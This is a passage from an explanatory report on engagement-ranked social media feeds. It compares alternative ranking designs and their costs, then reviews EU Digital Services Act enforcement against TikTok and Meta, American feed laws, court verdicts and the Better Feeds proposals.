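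For features that people can switch on or off, such as autoplay, the default may matter more than the feature. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case, compared two ways of offering a setting that hides like counts. When people had to turn it on, 0.72% did so. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. The first figure probably understates how many people wanted the setting, because few would have looked for it. The second probably overstates it, because some people never change their settings. But most people switched the counts back on, so a default that users can change doesn't simply impose the designer's preference.

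The effects of such design changes can be modest. In an internal Instagram study, hiding like counts reduced reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others by 2% and had no effect on general well-being.

Few people use controls they have to find. Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had turned off the ranked feed. One platform increased use as much as tenfold with techniques such as prompting people or putting the control on each item. Low use doesn't prove that people are satisfied with their feeds. Most of the *Compass* participants with a separate settings page rarely returned to it, even though their feeds matched their requests less well.

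### What the designs need and what they cost

The designs differ in how much a platform must know before using them. The evidence for the drawbacks in the table comes from live tests for surveys and quality scores, and from simulations or small studies for most of the other designs.

| Design | What the platform must know | Likely cost to the platform | How the new measure can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
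| Predicted survey answers | Honest answers from a random sample | Some clicks, perhaps repaid in retention | The company picks a flattering question, or creators learn what the model favours |
| Quality scores | What counts as quality | Some viewing at first | Creators copy the outward signs of quality |
| Stated values | Each user's weights and a rating for every post | Unmeasured, plus the cost of rating posts | Posts display a value insincerely |
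| Enrichment over temptation | Ratings, clicks and people's alternatives | Viewing, when people have better things to do | The company underrates the alternatives |
| Questions in the feed | What users say as they watch | Unmeasured | The company suggests preferences that suit it |
| Penalty for shifting tastes | A forecast of tastes and a baseline | 8–30% of engagement in simulation | The system exploits errors in the forecast |
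| Path-specific objective | How tastes would change by default | Little accuracy in simulation | Unplanned shifts accumulate |
| Pauses, caps and defaults | Very little about the user | Some viewing time | The company makes pauses easy to dismiss |

Pauses and defaults are the easiest designs to introduce because the platform doesn't have to work out what anybody wants. For the same reason, they can't improve what the feed contains. A pause after the first clip might have reminded the commuter that she had opened the app for the news, but the next item would still have been another clip.

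Adding survey-based terms to the ranking score can move the summary up in the ranking, and platforms already have the data and software to use them. They are a better first step than penalizing the system for shifting users' tastes, which depends on forecasts that nobody has tested on real people. A platform could still run such forecasts before launching a system trained for long-run engagement. Even a rough forecast would be useful if it showed that one candidate system would shift people's tastes much further than another.

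## What the law requires of engagement-ranked feeds

Many of the safer designs shorten visits, at least at first, and a platform funded by advertising earns less when people watch less. Suppose readers spend 40 minutes a day on the news app's current feed and 5% of them leave each month. With a safer feed, they would spend 32 minutes a day and 3% would leave each month. If income is proportional to viewing time, a new reader eventually brings in 40/0.05 = 800 units under the current feed and 32/0.03 ≈ 1,067 under the safer one. The safer feed earns 20% less in the first month and takes 28 months to catch up in total income, but it eventually earns a third more. If it reduced monthly departures only to 4%, the eventual totals would be equal, and a company that preferred money sooner would keep the current feed.

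The tests at Facebook and YouTube in which viewing fell and later recovered suggest that a patient company can profit from a better feed. But that profit comes from people who would otherwise have left or used the app less. The company has no commercial reason to change the feed for hooked users, who return even though they gain almost nothing from a session. Competition also discourages change, since people who saw fewer toxic posts on Facebook spent more time on other social media. A rule that binds every platform reduces the risk of losing users' time to rivals.

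### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, doesn't ban engagement ranking, but five of its duties apply to feeds that use it. The first covers all but small platforms, and the other four cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | What the platform must do | What the duty leaves open |
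|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 27) | Explain in its terms the main ranking parameters and why some matter more | The platform need not publish weights or the training reward |
| Feed without profiling (Article 38) | Offer such an option for each recommender system | The profiled feed can remain the default |
| Systemic risk (Articles 34 and 35) | Assess every year how its design, including ranking, contributes to risks such as harm to mental health, and reduce them | The Act sets no acceptable level of risk |
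| Audit (Article 37) | Pay for an independent audit every year | Auditors check compliance, not whether users endorse what they watch |
| Data access (Article 40) | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | Researchers get records, not the power to run experiments |

A feed without profiling need not be chronological. It could show everyone the day's most-clicked posts, which would still favour compelling content. The risk duty goes furthest because it can apply to the reward that the recommender is trained to maximise.

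Article 28 of the Digital Services Act adds a duty to protect minors. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, published more than 60 pages of guidelines on this duty in July 2025 (Galissaire, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, 2026). The guidelines advise platforms to prioritize what children explicitly ask for and to use engagement signals only when this is in the child's best interests (5Rights Foundation, *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the guidelines as the first regulatory framework to distinguish explicit requests from engagement signals.

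### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission's first two preliminary findings on addictive design mostly concern the interface. In February 2026, the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender, and called its time-management tools too easy to dismiss (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, it made similar objections to Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its ranking "less engagement-oriented". A separate investigation into whether Meta's ranking draws minors into "rabbit holes" was still open.

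The third finding concerns ranking directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November, states that the more users interact with one kind of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, including videos about sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called the case the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere, to their knowledge. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and concentrated on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

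The Commission also found that TikTok's ranking puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*. The Commission's suggested remedies include giving more weight to explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. These would change what the recommender is rewarded for, which a screen-time reminder does not. But likes, comments and shares would still affect the ranking, and rewarding comments can encourage provocation, as rewarding replies did on X. Following explicit preferences can also cause harm, since a teenager with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos.

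TikTok's evidence for its safeguards is poor. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined the company's 2025 risk report. TikTok's main safeguard spaces out similar videos that its rules allow, but the report supports its lower risk rating with figures on removals of videos that break the rules. Those figures don't measure whether users still repeatedly receive permitted videos on the same theme.

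None of the three findings is final. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The addictive-design case against Meta, which disputes the allegations, was still open at the start of December, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Either company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

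A case can also end in a settlement. On 30 November, the Commission made Meta's promises legally binding in another case, which was about reporting illegal content (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*).

### Is the legal basis clear enough?

Julian Morgan's essay *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the addictive-design findings may not survive in court. A public authority may punish only breaches of rules that are clear enough to follow, and the DSA neither defines addictive design nor mentions autoplay or infinite scroll. The Commission could have issued guidelines on reducing this risk but had not. Morgan suspects that the Commission wants leverage to negotiate a redesign more than it wants a ruling. The Commission's first DSA fine, against X, came about seventeen months after the preliminary findings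 in that case, so a similar pace would put decisions on TikTok and Meta in 2027 or later.

The objection is strong against specific demands, such as having autoplay off by default, but weaker against the general concern, because the Act's recitals, which explain its aims without imposing duties, mention interfaces that may cause addictive behaviour. The November case may have an even stronger legal basis. Articles 34 and 35 mention both recommender systems and mental well-being, so the Commission doesn't have to define addiction to bring it.

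Two proposed laws would set clearer rules. One is the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, of 17 September 2026, which would limit children's access to social media. For users under 18, it would also ban designs likely to encourage compulsive use, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. According to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*, minors would be able to tune and reset their recommendations, and very large platforms would have to prove that their services are safe by design.

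Martin reports that the proposal would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform could comply by adding a survey answer to its ranking score with a weight of 0.01, which is too little to lift the summary above the clip and would leave the feed unchanged.

For adults, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would let people switch off features such as endless scrolling, but members of the European Parliament quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* want those features off by default. Few people use optional controls, which supports the members' position. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances in the text but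 question its scope and coherence. Parliament and the member states still have to consider both proposals.

### American feed laws and free speech

New York and California have passed laws that target personalised feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) bars platforms from showing under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines this, broadly, as a feed that uses information about the user or their device to select or rank users' posts, with exceptions for content the user has asked for, such as posts from accounts they follow. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025. California's SB 976, also from 2024, has a similar definition, and neither definition mentions engagement or reward.

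Platforms argue that ranking is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a feed that applies a company's own content standards as expression. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behavior. Ranking purely by engagement may therefore have the weakest claim to protection, while a law that ordered platforms to promote "quality" would be easier to challenge. Real feeds combine engagement ranking with the company's own safety and quality rules.

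In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand against a trade association's challenge, but blocked its requirement that platforms hide like counts from minors by default. The court thought some feeds might be expressive and others not, so it did not settle the question for every platform. Google, Meta and TikTok then filed their own challenges.

### What the juries decided

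Platforms can be sued for damages even where no law regulates feeds. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said that using their platforms since childhood had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child sexual exploitation and the company's public claims about safety. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

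Neither verdict establishes that ranking caused harm. The Los Angeles jury considered each platform's design and operation as a whole, along with the companies' failure to warn users, and did not say how much any one feature contributed. The New Mexico verdict was about unfair practices and misleading statements.

The largest sum is from a settlement, which establishes no facts about ranking either. TechCentral.ie reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to end a suit in which most US states accused it of designing addictive features and concealing research on their harms. The article puts Meta's maximum EU fine at more than €12 billion, so US litigation may already be the stronger financial incentive. TikTok has settled with Alabama, but EU officials told Martin that settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as their own case.

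### Testing the remedies against the loop

A chronological feed stops the system from using what it learns to choose the next post. But it favours whoever posts most often, and it still shows people the accounts that an earlier ranked feed led them to follow. On Facebook and Instagram, it also showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. It makes little sense for services like TikTok, where most videos come from strangers.

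Banning personalisation for minors stops a feed from learning an individual child's weaknesses, but the system can still learn what works on users in general, as the bandit did when it settled on the politician's angry face. A ban can also expose users to more toxic posts if their personalised feeds had been limiting them, as on the Indian platform.

*Better Feeds*, the 2025 expert report, proposes changing what feeds optimise instead of banning personalisation. It recommends that minors get, by default, feeds designed for long-term value that users would recognise on reflection. This recommendation comes closest to making feeds relevant, but a regulator would need a way to check whether a feed provides that value, and a platform could pick a measure that makes its feed look good.

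The report therefore also recommends that platforms disclose the data and weights behind their rankings, how they measure long-term value, and the metrics they use to judge product teams. Those metrics matter because if teams are judged on engagement, product tests can push the feed back toward it even when the ranking formula looks harmless. Disclosure alone doesn't change a feed. Twitter published its large weight for replies in 2023, yet ragebait remained a problem for years. But without the published weights, outsiders would have struggled to identify replies as a likely cause.

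*Better Feeds* would also require long-term holdouts, with published results and independent audits. These would catch slow harms but raise an ethical problem. Martin describes an internal TikTok review of a control group, about 10% of users, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The case is a strong reason not to withhold known protections for the sake of measurement, though it doesn't prove that the missing changes would have saved him. A law could instead require platforms to give the holdout group a less engagement-driven feed, and could let regulators end a test early.

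### The case for restraint

The evidence of harm is uneven, and many people are content with how much they use their phones. A uniform limit would burden them to help people who struggle to control their use. Rules for minors also require platforms to estimate or check ages, which can mean collecting more data about adults. Detailed rules are easier for Meta to follow than for a new competitor. A government that can decide which posts count as valuable could also favour its allies.

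These are good reasons to avoid prescribing one ranking for everybody. They are weaker reasons to oppose a rule that a "not interested" tap must keep working, because the user makes that choice and no official has to judge the video. They also don't justify secrecy about rewards and test results. If the harm is as small as the companies say, publishing results from holdout tests would be the best way to show it.
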